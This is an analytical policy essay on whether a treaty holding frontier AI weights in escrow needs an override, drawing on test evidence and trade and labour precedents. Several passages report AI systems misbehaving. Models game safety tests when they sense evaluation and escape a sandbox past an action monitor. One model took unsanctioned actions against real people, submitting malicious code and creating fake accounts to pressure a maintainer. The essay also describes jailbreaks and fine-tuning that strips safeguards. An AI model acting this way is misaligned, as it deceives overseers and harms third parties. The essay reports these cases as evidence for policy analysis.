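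The risk of losing the weights also grows with the number of sites that host them. If 40 treaty members each hosted the weights and each site had an independent 1% chance per year of losing them, the chance of at least one loss within three years would be 70%, compared with 3% for a single central site with the same security. Central hosting is not safe either. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached even the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation, and that only the top two protect against determined states.

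A thief who extracted the model would have a copy that never expired and would be free to remove its safeguards, while honest recipients would still depend on their next licence. The host could respond by ending everyone else's access, but that would take the model away from the people trying to defend themselves against the thief.

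## Would the danger be known in time, and would stopping still help?

An override protects people only if somebody recognises the danger while the override still works, and if locking up one copy changes what people elsewhere can do. The earlier calculations mostly assumed that tests catch 80% of dangerous models. If 2% of models are dangerous and the other figures stay the same, an override that nobody misuses is better than none as long as tests catch at least about a quarter of the dangerous models. If 1% are dangerous, tests have to catch at least about half. So the tests needn't be excellent, but they have to work on models that can often tell when somebody is testing them.

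### What tests could establish in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models before their developers release them. A common way to oversee an AI agent is to have a second model review its actions and written reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

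凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives some of the study's figures. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs. Without writing down any reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes, compared with six minutes for the best earlier model. The institute also told models to escape from a weakly protected simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. Of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out, 45% succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. However, Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

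How much a model's awareness of a test changes its behaviour is less clear. In its audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for signs of this using tools that read a model's internal state. Awareness of the test appeared to shape a choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to near American levels within a few months.

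In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, which is the opposite of the obvious worry that a model behaves well only because it suspects a test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially improved or worsened its results, depending on whether the stated purpose was right.

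A panel that relied on such tests might therefore block more safe models as well as miss dangerous ones. When dangerous models are rare enough, poor tests strengthen the case for a release that nobody can stop. If 1% of models were dangerous and the false alarm rate were 20% instead of the 10% assumed earlier, even an override that nobody misused would be worth less than automatic release (7.52 against 7.90).

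These findings are mostly about how a model tends to behave. A recipient with the weights can retrain the model to behave differently, so a panel worried about misuse needs to know what the model is capable of. Test results depend heavily on how much effort the testers make. In a Lyptus Research study reported by The Decoder, with a limit of two million tokens (short pieces of text), GPT-5.3 Codex could complete hacking tasks that take a human 3.1 hours. With ten million tokens, the figure rose to 10.5 hours. A government with a large computing budget could get more from an escrowed model than a test on a small budget had suggested.

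Outside testers may also see only part of the evidence. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, the American research organisation METR (2026) assessed whether the model could automate AI research. METR could use the model over a network, and Anthropic answered a questionnaire and made a researcher available for interview. METR thought full automation was unlikely but said it was uncertain about this. It later published a broader assessment based on much more of Anthropic's internal information.

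### Dangers that people found after release

In July 2026 AISI discovered that models had acted against real people during its hacking tests. One of them was Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June, three to eight weeks earlier. AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

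Newer models behaved better when the two organisations investigated, but the organisations disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness of the test. If the model's developers and testers can't settle that question, an escrow panel would probably struggle with it too.

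The incident also led AISI to pause its highest-risk hacking tests, and it could resume most of its testing only at the start of October, about two months after reporting the incident, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If a release date had fallen in September, a treaty that relied on those tests would have had no result to use.

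Other discoveries were quicker. The reported jailbreak that led to the order to suspend Fable 5 surfaced within three days of the model's release. In November, outside researchers ran its successor, Fable 5.2, on a set of tests that tempt models to cheat, and at first found it almost unbelievably honest. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that adding a line to one test, telling the model that the test measured its behaviour, cut its rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

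If most dangers came to light this fast, three years in escrow would be ample time to find them, and that would be a reason to keep an override. But these cases are a biased sample, because all three Claude models were less than six months old in early December 2026, and nobody could yet have found a danger in them that takes a year to discover.

Whether a danger is recognised before release also depends on who uses the model during the escrow. Suppose tests at the deposit catch half of all dangerous models. If the public has hosted access, and each year of use exposes half of the remaining dangers, people will have recognised about 94% of dangerous models by the release date. If only the laboratory uses the model, and each year exposes a tenth of the remaining dangers, the figure is about 64%. These rates are guesses, but they suggest that a treaty with an override should require the laboratory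 to offer the model to outside users during the escrow. Even then, hosted use would not reveal what the model could do after retraining.

Recognising a danger after release helps only if somebody can still act. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosted, and outsiders then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, because it has published that model's weights and people download them more than three million times a month. The possibility of discovering a danger late is therefore a strong reason to release only capabilities that somebody can withdraw.

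### How far behind the open models are

Even if a panel recognised a danger in time, stopping the release might achieve little, because other developers publish the weights of comparable models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months. Open models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

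The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. It also ran models ten times each on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the network, it got as far as a closed model that was almost seven months older.

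Suppose the model in the example is at the frontier when the laboratory deposits it on 1 January 2027. If the lag holds, anyone will be able to download an equivalent by between May and August 2027, and equivalents will have been public for 29 to 32 of the 36 months before the release date. Lyptus Research's estimate of a 5.7-month lag gives about 30 months, and the estimates of 6 to 12 months that Casper and colleagues cite give 24 to 30.

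On any of these figures, and on the older estimate mentioned earlier, a release in 2030 would add little danger or benefit. The override would then prevent little harm, but using it could still damage the treaty. In the earlier example, where 5% of models are dangerous and each blocked release subtracts 5 for broken trust, an honest override is worth 5.9, against −0.5 for automatic release. If open equivalents reduced both the benefit and the harm of release to a twentieth, the override would be worth about −0.35 and automatic release about −0.03. The override is better only if release still has at least a tenth of its original effect. This assumes that recipients would resent losing an old model as much as a new one, which may be too pessimistic.

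The estimate covers only hacking, and AISI warns against applying it to other abilities, so it can't show whether open models are equally close to closed ones on biological weapons. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, which probably makes the lag look slightly longer than it is. It also declined to predict whether open models would match a large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

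Later evidence on that jump is mixed. In July, British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* placed it significantly below the newest closed models. On the simulated network it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, TechInformed reported. But Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a set of long hacking tasks on which every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models began solving some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has now solved some too. A lag of months still looks right for most tasks, but a model that went into escrow just after a jump might remain unusual for longer.

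### When stopping the release would still matter

The calculation changes if the treaty also restricts open models, or if the escrow holds something that doesn't go stale.

| What happens | Time to study the asset before release | Open equivalents on the release date | What a stop would achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sealed model, with open models unrestricted | 36 months | Public for 29 to 32 months | Very little |
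| A sealed model, with a worldwide ban on better open models | 36 months | None, if the ban works | It would keep a real advantage from spreading |
| A model that the laboratory replaces every quarter | At most 3 months | Still 1 to 7 months away | It would give defenders a few months |
| Chips | None that reveals what people will run in 2030 | Not applicable | It would limit training and large-scale use |

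A treaty banning new open models would preserve the gap that existed when it took effect. If that was the day of the deposit, the best downloadable models would stay four to seven months behind the sealed one until 2030. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task a frontier model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the sealed model could complete tasks about two to three times as long as the best open models could. That lead could be enough to cross a dangerous threshold, which would give the panel its best reason to want an override. The recipients would also have their best reason to refuse one, because the lead would make the model worth waiting for.

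China would have to join the ban, because most of the capable open models are Chinese. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, opposes a ban in the United States. He argues that the two countries could more easily agree on common safety standards if both made frontier open models, since their commitments would then be comparable. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether anyone could implement a ban. A ban also wouldn't remove the copies people already had.

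Secrecy might also lengthen the lag. American officials have accused Moonshot AI of distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers, and according to The Decoder, the Kimi K3 results lend the accusation some support. If open developers rely on this method, they would take longer to match a model that nobody outside the laboratory could use. But then only the laboratory's staff would be looking for dangers, so the treaty would involve a trade-off between keeping the model distinctive and learning more about it.

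A deposit that the laboratory replaces every quarter would keep its value, but the panel would have at most three months to study the version due for release. The drafters would also have little idea in 2027 of what they were promising. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model can complete was doubling every eight months, which implies 23-fold growth over three years. Its February estimate of 4.7 months implies about 200-fold growth, and newer models then exceeded even that projection. A safety test written in 2027 would probably be a poor fit for the model eventually released, which favours leaving the judgement to a panel.

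The panel would not need to hold such a model for long. AISI calls the lag a "preparation time" for defenders, who can use the best closed models to repair systems before open ones catch up. If the deposited model was new on the release date, open equivalents would appear four to seven months later. Under the capped hold described earlier, the first 90 days would end before then. The final 90-day renewal would begin after six months, when equivalents might already be public or, at most, about a month away. A 270-day cap therefore seems long enough for hacking dangers while the lag lasts, and it gives up less protection than it appears to.

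Chips have no downloadable equivalent. They age, but a recipient can use them to run whatever model is best in 2030, so no test in 2027 could show how dangerous handing them over would be. Withholding them would hardly affect small attacks, since a full attempt at the simulated network cost AISI an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. It would matter more for training new models or running very many copies. Because the chips' later uses are hard to predict, expiring licences suit them better than a single decision on the release date.

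### Making the released weights safer

The panel would have much less reason to stop a release if developers could build weights that stayed safe no matter who had them. But anyone with the weights can remove most current safeguards. They can run the model without separate filters, such as the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5. They can also undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on chosen examples.

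Casper and colleagues report that dozens of fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment to the weights, have consistently undone even the best safety training. Some methods are designed to resist tampering, for example by simulating an attack during training. Their developers often report that the safeguards survive fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more. When other teams attack the same kinds of model, the best safeguards last only several hundred steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Even an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, which is well within a state's means.

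People can often get round a model's safeguards without retraining it. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers succeeded by asking again. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found GLM-5.2 somewhat harder to trick than other Chinese open models, but noted that people who run an open model on their own machines can get round its safeguards however robust they are.

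A safety test for an escrow should measure the model after a skilled team has tried to make it dangerous. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported such a test before release. Such a test would catch dangerous models that a test of the model as deposited would miss, but it would also fail some models that recipients would have used harmlessly.

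Filtering the training data has given better results. Developers remove documents about a dangerous subject before training, so the model never learns it. A 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues used a multi-stage filter that took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents. The resulting model knew much less about biological threats, even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning. But another team found that the filtering in gpt-oss had been ineffective. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific field, and that it does little about narrow topics or a model's general tendency to help with harmful requests. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

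O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when they gave it a text containing the answer, such as a scientific paper. A recipient could therefore recover some of what the filter had removed by connecting the model to a library or a search engine. Nobody appears to have measured how much help this would give with a real weapon.

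A filter might still make an irrevocable release more acceptable. On the earlier figures, releasing weights is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is below about 4.8%. If filtering reduced the harm by three quarters and the benefit by a tenth, that limit would rise to about 15%. But the parties would have to agree on the filter before the laboratory trained the model, because it is very hard to remove knowledge a model has already learned. If a panel discovered in December 2029 that the model knew too much biology, a hold would give defenders time to prepare, but the laboratory would probably have to train a new model to fix the problem.

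Another approach is split deployment, in which recipients would run most of the model's weights and a host would keep the rest. The host could stop the model by refusing to run its part. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part of a small model, and that little is known about how the difficulty grows with size. The recipient's and host's machines would also have to communicate for every piece of text the model produced, which would slow it down. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, could in principle keep a model encrypted while recipients ran it, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, far fewer than a frontier model has.

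## Have such overrides been used for emergencies or for delay?

Whether the recipients can accept an override depends on how often its holder would use it merely to delay, and the calculations so far rest on a guess about that. Three cases offer some evidence: the end of textile quotas, the opening of European labour markets after 2004, and the suspension of Fable 5. In the first two, incumbents had promised others access by a fixed date but could withhold it for a while. In the third, a government cut off access that people already had.

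### Textile quotas that ended on a fixed date

From 1974, rich countries set quotas on textiles and clothing from poorer ones under the Multifibre Arrangement. Governments meant the arrangement to be temporary but kept extending it for two decades. The Agreement on Textiles and Clothing replaced it on 1 January 1995, the day the World Trade Organization (WTO) began. The new agreement set a ten-year timetable for ending the quotas, and its Article 9 ruled out any extension.

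Importing countries had to bring textiles under normal trade rules in four steps, according to UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body. The first step, on 1 January 1995, covered 16% of the products, measured by import volume in 1990. Another 17% followed in 1998 and 18% in 2002, which left 49% for the last step on 1 January 2005.

In practice, importers left even more to the end. The percentages applied to all textile products, including many that had never been under a quota. Each importer chose which products to free first, as long as each early step included some yarn, fabric, made-up articles and clothing. The Commonwealth's *Agreement on Textiles and Clothing* notes that this flexibility let countries lift restrictions on only a limited number of products in the first two steps. An importer could therefore keep to the timetable for seven years while exposing its industry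 to little new competition.

The WTO's *Agreement on Textiles and Clothing* did require the remaining quotas to grow faster at each stage. A quota that had been rising by 6% a year more than doubled over the decade, but one that had been rising by 1% a year grew by only about 16%, so the tightest quotas remained restrictive.

A staged release of an AI model would have the same weakness if the incumbent could choose what each stage contained, because the incumbent would start with whatever the recipients could already download.

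Producers who stood to lose from the end of the textile quotas tried to postpone it. In March 2004, textile associations from the United States, Turkey, Mexico and elsewhere called for the quotas to continue until the end of 2007. Some smaller exporters, such as Mauritius, also wanted a delay, because the quotas protected their share of the market from China. The WTO's members did not agree to a delay, and according to the WTO, the agreement and all restrictions under it ended on 1 January 2005.

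### Fifty-five safeguards in ten years

During those ten years, an importing country could still impose a new quota, called a safeguard, if a surge of imports seriously damaged its industry or actually threatened to. The country had to show that the cause was imports, not new technology or changing tastes. It could apply the quota to a single exporting country and owed that country no compensation. The quota could last at most three years and could not start below the recent level of trade. A standing panel, the Textiles Monitoring Body, reviewed each case.

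Kim and Reinert (2007), in *Textile and Clothing Safeguards*, describe 55 such actions and the result of the review for 47 of them:

| Importing country | Safeguard actions, 1995–2004 | Upheld on review |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 9 of the 24 with a reported result |
| Argentina | 13 | 2 |
| Brazil | 9 | 7 |
| Colombia | 4 | Not reported |
| Ecuador | 2 | Not reported |
| Poland | 1 | 0 |

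The reviewers thus upheld 18 of the 47 uses. The other 29 were not all dishonest, since governments withdrew or settled some of them, and a government can sincerely believe in a weak case. But this is a poor record for a power that members had agreed to use "as sparingly as possible". The United States used it 23 times in the first year.

The agreement also had an emergency route that let a government act first and consult the exporter afterwards in "highly unusual and critical circumstances". Governments began 22 of the 55 actions this way, apparently including all 13 of Argentina's. Argentina had suffered a real shock when Brazil devalued its currency in January 1999 and Brazilian goods suddenly became cheaper. But the two actions that the reviewers upheld were against Pakistan and South Korea, not Brazil, and the reviewers attached conditions to both.

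Losing a review did not always end a restriction quickly. In a dispute over Indian wool shirts, a WTO panel held that an importing country did not have to lift a quota merely because the reviewers had declined to endorse it. In March 1999 the United States restricted combed cotton yarn from Pakistan for three years. The WTO's appeal judges ruled against the restriction in October 2001, and the United States lifted it that November, about 32 months into its 36-month term. The American yarn industry got nearly all the protection a lawful quota would have given it. An escrow panel could delay a release in the same way unless the review finished well before the hold expired.

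After 2000, safeguards almost disappeared, with only three in the last four years. Kim and Reinert say that members became more circumspect, which may mean that the reviews and lost disputes had deterred them. A less flattering explanation is that importers had little need for an override, because the timetable already gave them the delay they wanted. Most of the sensitive goods were still under quota, and a government could not impose a safeguard on goods that it already held under quota.

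### An extra safeguard against China

China, which joined the WTO in December 2001, had to accept a looser safeguard on its textiles until the end of 2008. Kim and Reinert report that the clause was absent from the draft accession protocol and was added later. An importer that believed Chinese textiles were disrupting its market could ask for talks, and the request alone obliged China to hold its shipments to no more than 7.5% above their recent level, or 6% for wool. The rules barely defined disruption, and the importer did not have to report to any WTO body. Each restriction lasted a year, but the importer could apply for another. When the United States used the clause against knitted fabric in 2003, its only evidence that China was responsible for the disruption was the average price of the Chinese imports.

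Chinese exports jumped when the quotas ended in January 2005, and importing governments began using this safeguard within months. The European Union negotiated limits on ten groups of products until the end of 2007, and the United States negotiated limits on 21 groups until the end of 2008. Some of the European limits filled up so fast that tens of millions of garments were stuck at ports by August 2005. The European shops that had ordered them complained, and the EU let the garments in within weeks.

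The exporter with the most to gain from the end of quotas therefore waited up to four more years for some goods. These limits also ended on schedule. A state that joined an AI escrow late, or that looked likely to overtake the incumbent once it had the model, might have to accept a similar side deal.

### Seven years for workers from the new EU members

On 1 May 2004 ten countries joined the European Union, whose citizens may normally work in any member state. The accession treaty let the 15 existing members keep restrictions on workers from eight of the ten (all except Cyprus and Malta) for up to seven years. This period had three stages, and members needed a reason to keep the restrictions only in the last one.

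| Stage | What a member had to show | Who restricted workers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2004 to April 2006 | Nothing | 12 of the 15 (all but Britain, Ireland and Sweden) |
| May 2006 to April 2009 | Nothing, but it had to notify the European Commission | 8 at the start, 4 by the end |
| May 2009 to April 2011 | Serious disturbances of its labour market, or a threat of them | Germany and Austria |

Spain, Portugal, Greece and Finland opened their labour markets at the start of the second stage, and Italy, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and France followed during that stage. Belgium and Denmark opened theirs on 1 May 2009, when they would have needed a reason to keep their restrictions.

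Germany and Austria gave the recession as their reason for keeping restrictions on workers from the new EU member states. Germany pointed to its shrinking economy, rising unemployment and many long-term unemployed and low-skilled workers. Austria made a similar case and stressed that it bordered new members where wages were much lower. The danger was plausible in the spring of 2009, and the German economy did shrink by about 5% that year. But German unemployment barely rose, and by 2010 it was back to roughly its 2008 level. Austria had one of the lowest unemployment rates in the EU throughout. Belgium and Denmark lifted their restrictions despite being in the same recession.

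The treaty required Germany and Austria to notify the Commission but not to get its approval, and the Commission did not take them to court. They did not have to review the evidence again when the forecasts proved too pessimistic, so the threat they had cited in 2009 was enough for two full years.

Britain also used the last stage, though more mildly. It had let the new workers in from the start but required them to register, and those who did not could lose access to some benefits. In 2009 it extended this scheme for two years. In 2019, eight years after the scheme ended, the UK Supreme Court ruled in *Gubeladze* that the extension had been disproportionate and therefore unlawful.

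The restrictions ended everywhere on 1 May 2011. Extending them would have required amending the accession treaty, and every member would have had to ratify the change, including the eight whose workers were restricted. The same seven-year limit applied to Romania and Bulgaria, which joined in 2007, and the restrictions on their workers ended on schedule on 1 January 2014.

The Romanian case also includes what looks like a real emergency. Spain had opened its labour market to Romanians in 2009, but in 2011, with more than 20% of its workforce unemployed, it asked to close the market to them again. This time the closure needed the Commission's approval, which the Commission gave until the end of 2012 and then extended for one more year.

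The last stage may be the best guide to how governments behave when they need a reason to delay. Two of the 15 members (13%) used it, or three counting Britain. When no reason was needed, 80% chose delay. The 13% rate is above the 7% misuse rate that cancelled out an override's value when 1% of models were dangerous, but well below the 34% break-even rate for a one-year hold. The comparison is rough because German ministers may have believed the reason they gave, and a panel doesn't face voters as a government does.

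### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The American order of June 2026 followed no timetable. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June to report how its researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies contacted the administration that night and the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to comply, without describing the threat. The letter arrived at 5.21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

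The government's reasons came out piecemeal:

- In the letter, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).
- David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that its chief executive had refused, as Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reported.
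- Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global (2026) reported.

The letter did not connect these risks to anything the models could do. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, but barred every foreign national and did not explain which military uses he had in mind. The essay calls the order's legal basis novel and uncertain because it is unclear whether answering a user's prompt counts as an export. The government had still given no official explanation when House members from both parties asked for one on 18 June, according to Duncan (2026) in The Washington Post. A customer sued over the order on 23 June.

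Anthropic said the jailbreak it had seen revealed a few minor software flaws that were already known, and it later reported that less capable models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do this, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by pausing access itself.

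Anthropic then trained the new classifier described earlier, which also blocks more harmless requests than before. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies were the first to get Mythos 5 back, on 26 June, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on both models four days later.

### A stop that worked, or a power over everyone's access

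A supporter of overrides can point out that the government stopped the model within about a day of hearing of a possible danger, and that users got it back with stronger safeguards. The government also had little to gain commercially from shutting down a leading American company. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that a White House official insisted that "our hands were tied" and that the quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon had nothing to do with the shutdown. Officials could not have settled the technical dispute overnight, and a short hold on weak evidence is a reasonable response to a danger that might be serious.

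But the order had no set end date, and Lutnick wrote that it would apply until further notice, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Kessler told Congress that this kind of letter, unlike a licence application, did not need sign-off from other departments. The safety case for the order also looks weak in retrospect. Anthropic says that the government's own testing centre examined both the old safeguards, which the order had treated as inadequate, and the new ones, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

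The terms of the release also went well beyond the reported flaw. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards for current and future models. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, notes that the department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The department set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. Some of these promises may be good for safety, but the recipients of an escrowed model would fear that a hold imposed over one danger would be lifted only after they made concessions on other matters.

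Officials have since described the power as a general source of leverage. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the president's voluntary process for sharing models before release. In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that allies can lose access to a frontier model overnight if the United States wishes.

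The two readings are compatible, because one describes how the government used the power in June and the other describes the power itself. A state deciding whether to join an escrow should give more weight to the second reading, because one restrained use is little evidence that the next will be restrained.

### End dates and standards of proof

| | Textile safeguards | Safeguards on Chinese textiles | EU labour restrictions | Order of 12 June 2026 |
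|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who could invoke it** | Any importing WTO member | Any importing WTO member | Each of the 15 older members | The US Commerce Department |
| **What it had to show** | Serious damage from imports, or an actual threat of it | Market disruption, barely defined | Nothing for five years, then a serious disturbance or a threat of one | Nothing to any outsider |
| **How often it was used** | 55 times | Several times by the United States, then negotiated limits | By 12 members, then 8, then 2 (3 with Britain) | Once |
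| **Latest possible end** | Three years, or the end of 2004 | The end of 2008 | April 2011 | None |
| **Did it end?** | Yes | Yes | Yes | After 18 days, but the government may reimpose it |
| **Did the release happen?** | On the promised date | Up to four years late for some goods | On the last permitted date in Germany and Austria | Access returned on 1 July, though nobody had promised it |

In the trade and labour cases, end dates restrained incumbents more reliably than standards of proof did. Importers often invoked the textile safeguard on grounds that failed review, and Germany and Austria met the labour test with a forecast that nobody checked. Every end date held, including two that powerful industries or governments wanted to move.

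The standards of proof still had some effect. The number of EU members with restrictions fell from four to two on the day that governments had to start giving a reason. Belgium and Denmark could have cited the same recession as Germany but chose not to. A requirement to give reasons seems to deter governments that only mildly want a delay but to do little to stop determined ones, and the incumbent in an escrow would probably be determined to delay.

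Whether an end date holds also depends on the rule for changing it. The Multifibre Arrangement had end dates, but governments kept postponing them. Exporters agreed because they feared that importers would otherwise impose something worse. The dates of 2005 and 2011 held because the waiting states could block any extension. An escrow should therefore require the recipients' consent to move the last date, and the incumbent and its allies should not be able to outvote them.

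The June order had no end date or standard of proof, yet it ended quickly, most likely because it also hurt Americans. The company could not check nationalities, so American businesses lost the model too, and some of the country's best-known security experts protested. If Americans had kept their access, there would have been less pressure to lift the order. American organisations got Mythos 5 back before foreign ones, which fits this explanation, as does the EU's release of garments stuck in European ports once its own shops complained.

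An escrow would have no such protection by default. If a panel delayed the release, only people abroad would suffer, and the laboratory's customers at home would notice nothing. This strengthens the case for the earlier suggestion that the incumbent be required to stop using the model while the recipients wait.

### How far these cases apply to a dangerous model

The textile and labour cases involved measurable harms. Import volumes and unemployment rates were public, yet governments still overstated or misjudged the danger. Claims about an AI model would be harder to check, and reviewers would find them harder to reject. A panel that wrongly rejected a claim about cotton yarn put some mills at risk, while one that wrongly rejected a warning about a biological weapon might be responsible for many deaths. Reviewers in an escrow would therefore probably defer to the override's holder more than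 the Textiles Monitoring Body did, and a standard of proof would restrain the holder even less.

Governments might also be more tempted to misuse an override on AI releases, because delaying a frontier model could prolong a state's military and commercial lead, whereas a textile safeguard protected one industry. But more of the stops might be sincere, because a government that stopped a dangerous release might be protecting its own people from a disaster. Which effect is larger can't be determined from the earlier cases.

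These cases are most clearly limited as precedents for firm end dates. Governments could accept an automatic end to quotas because a mistake would have been bearable and they could still respond to it. After 2005, a country facing a surge in clothing imports could use the WTO's general safeguard for up to eight years, though exporters could eventually demand compensation. Spain closed its labour market again two years after opening it. In escrow terms, the promises were close to irrevocable, but the releases were reversible. The cases therefore support a firm end date for hosted access or expiring chip licences, where somebody can still act after the date has passed. They give much weaker support to a firm date for releasing weights, because no government could restore the restriction afterwards.
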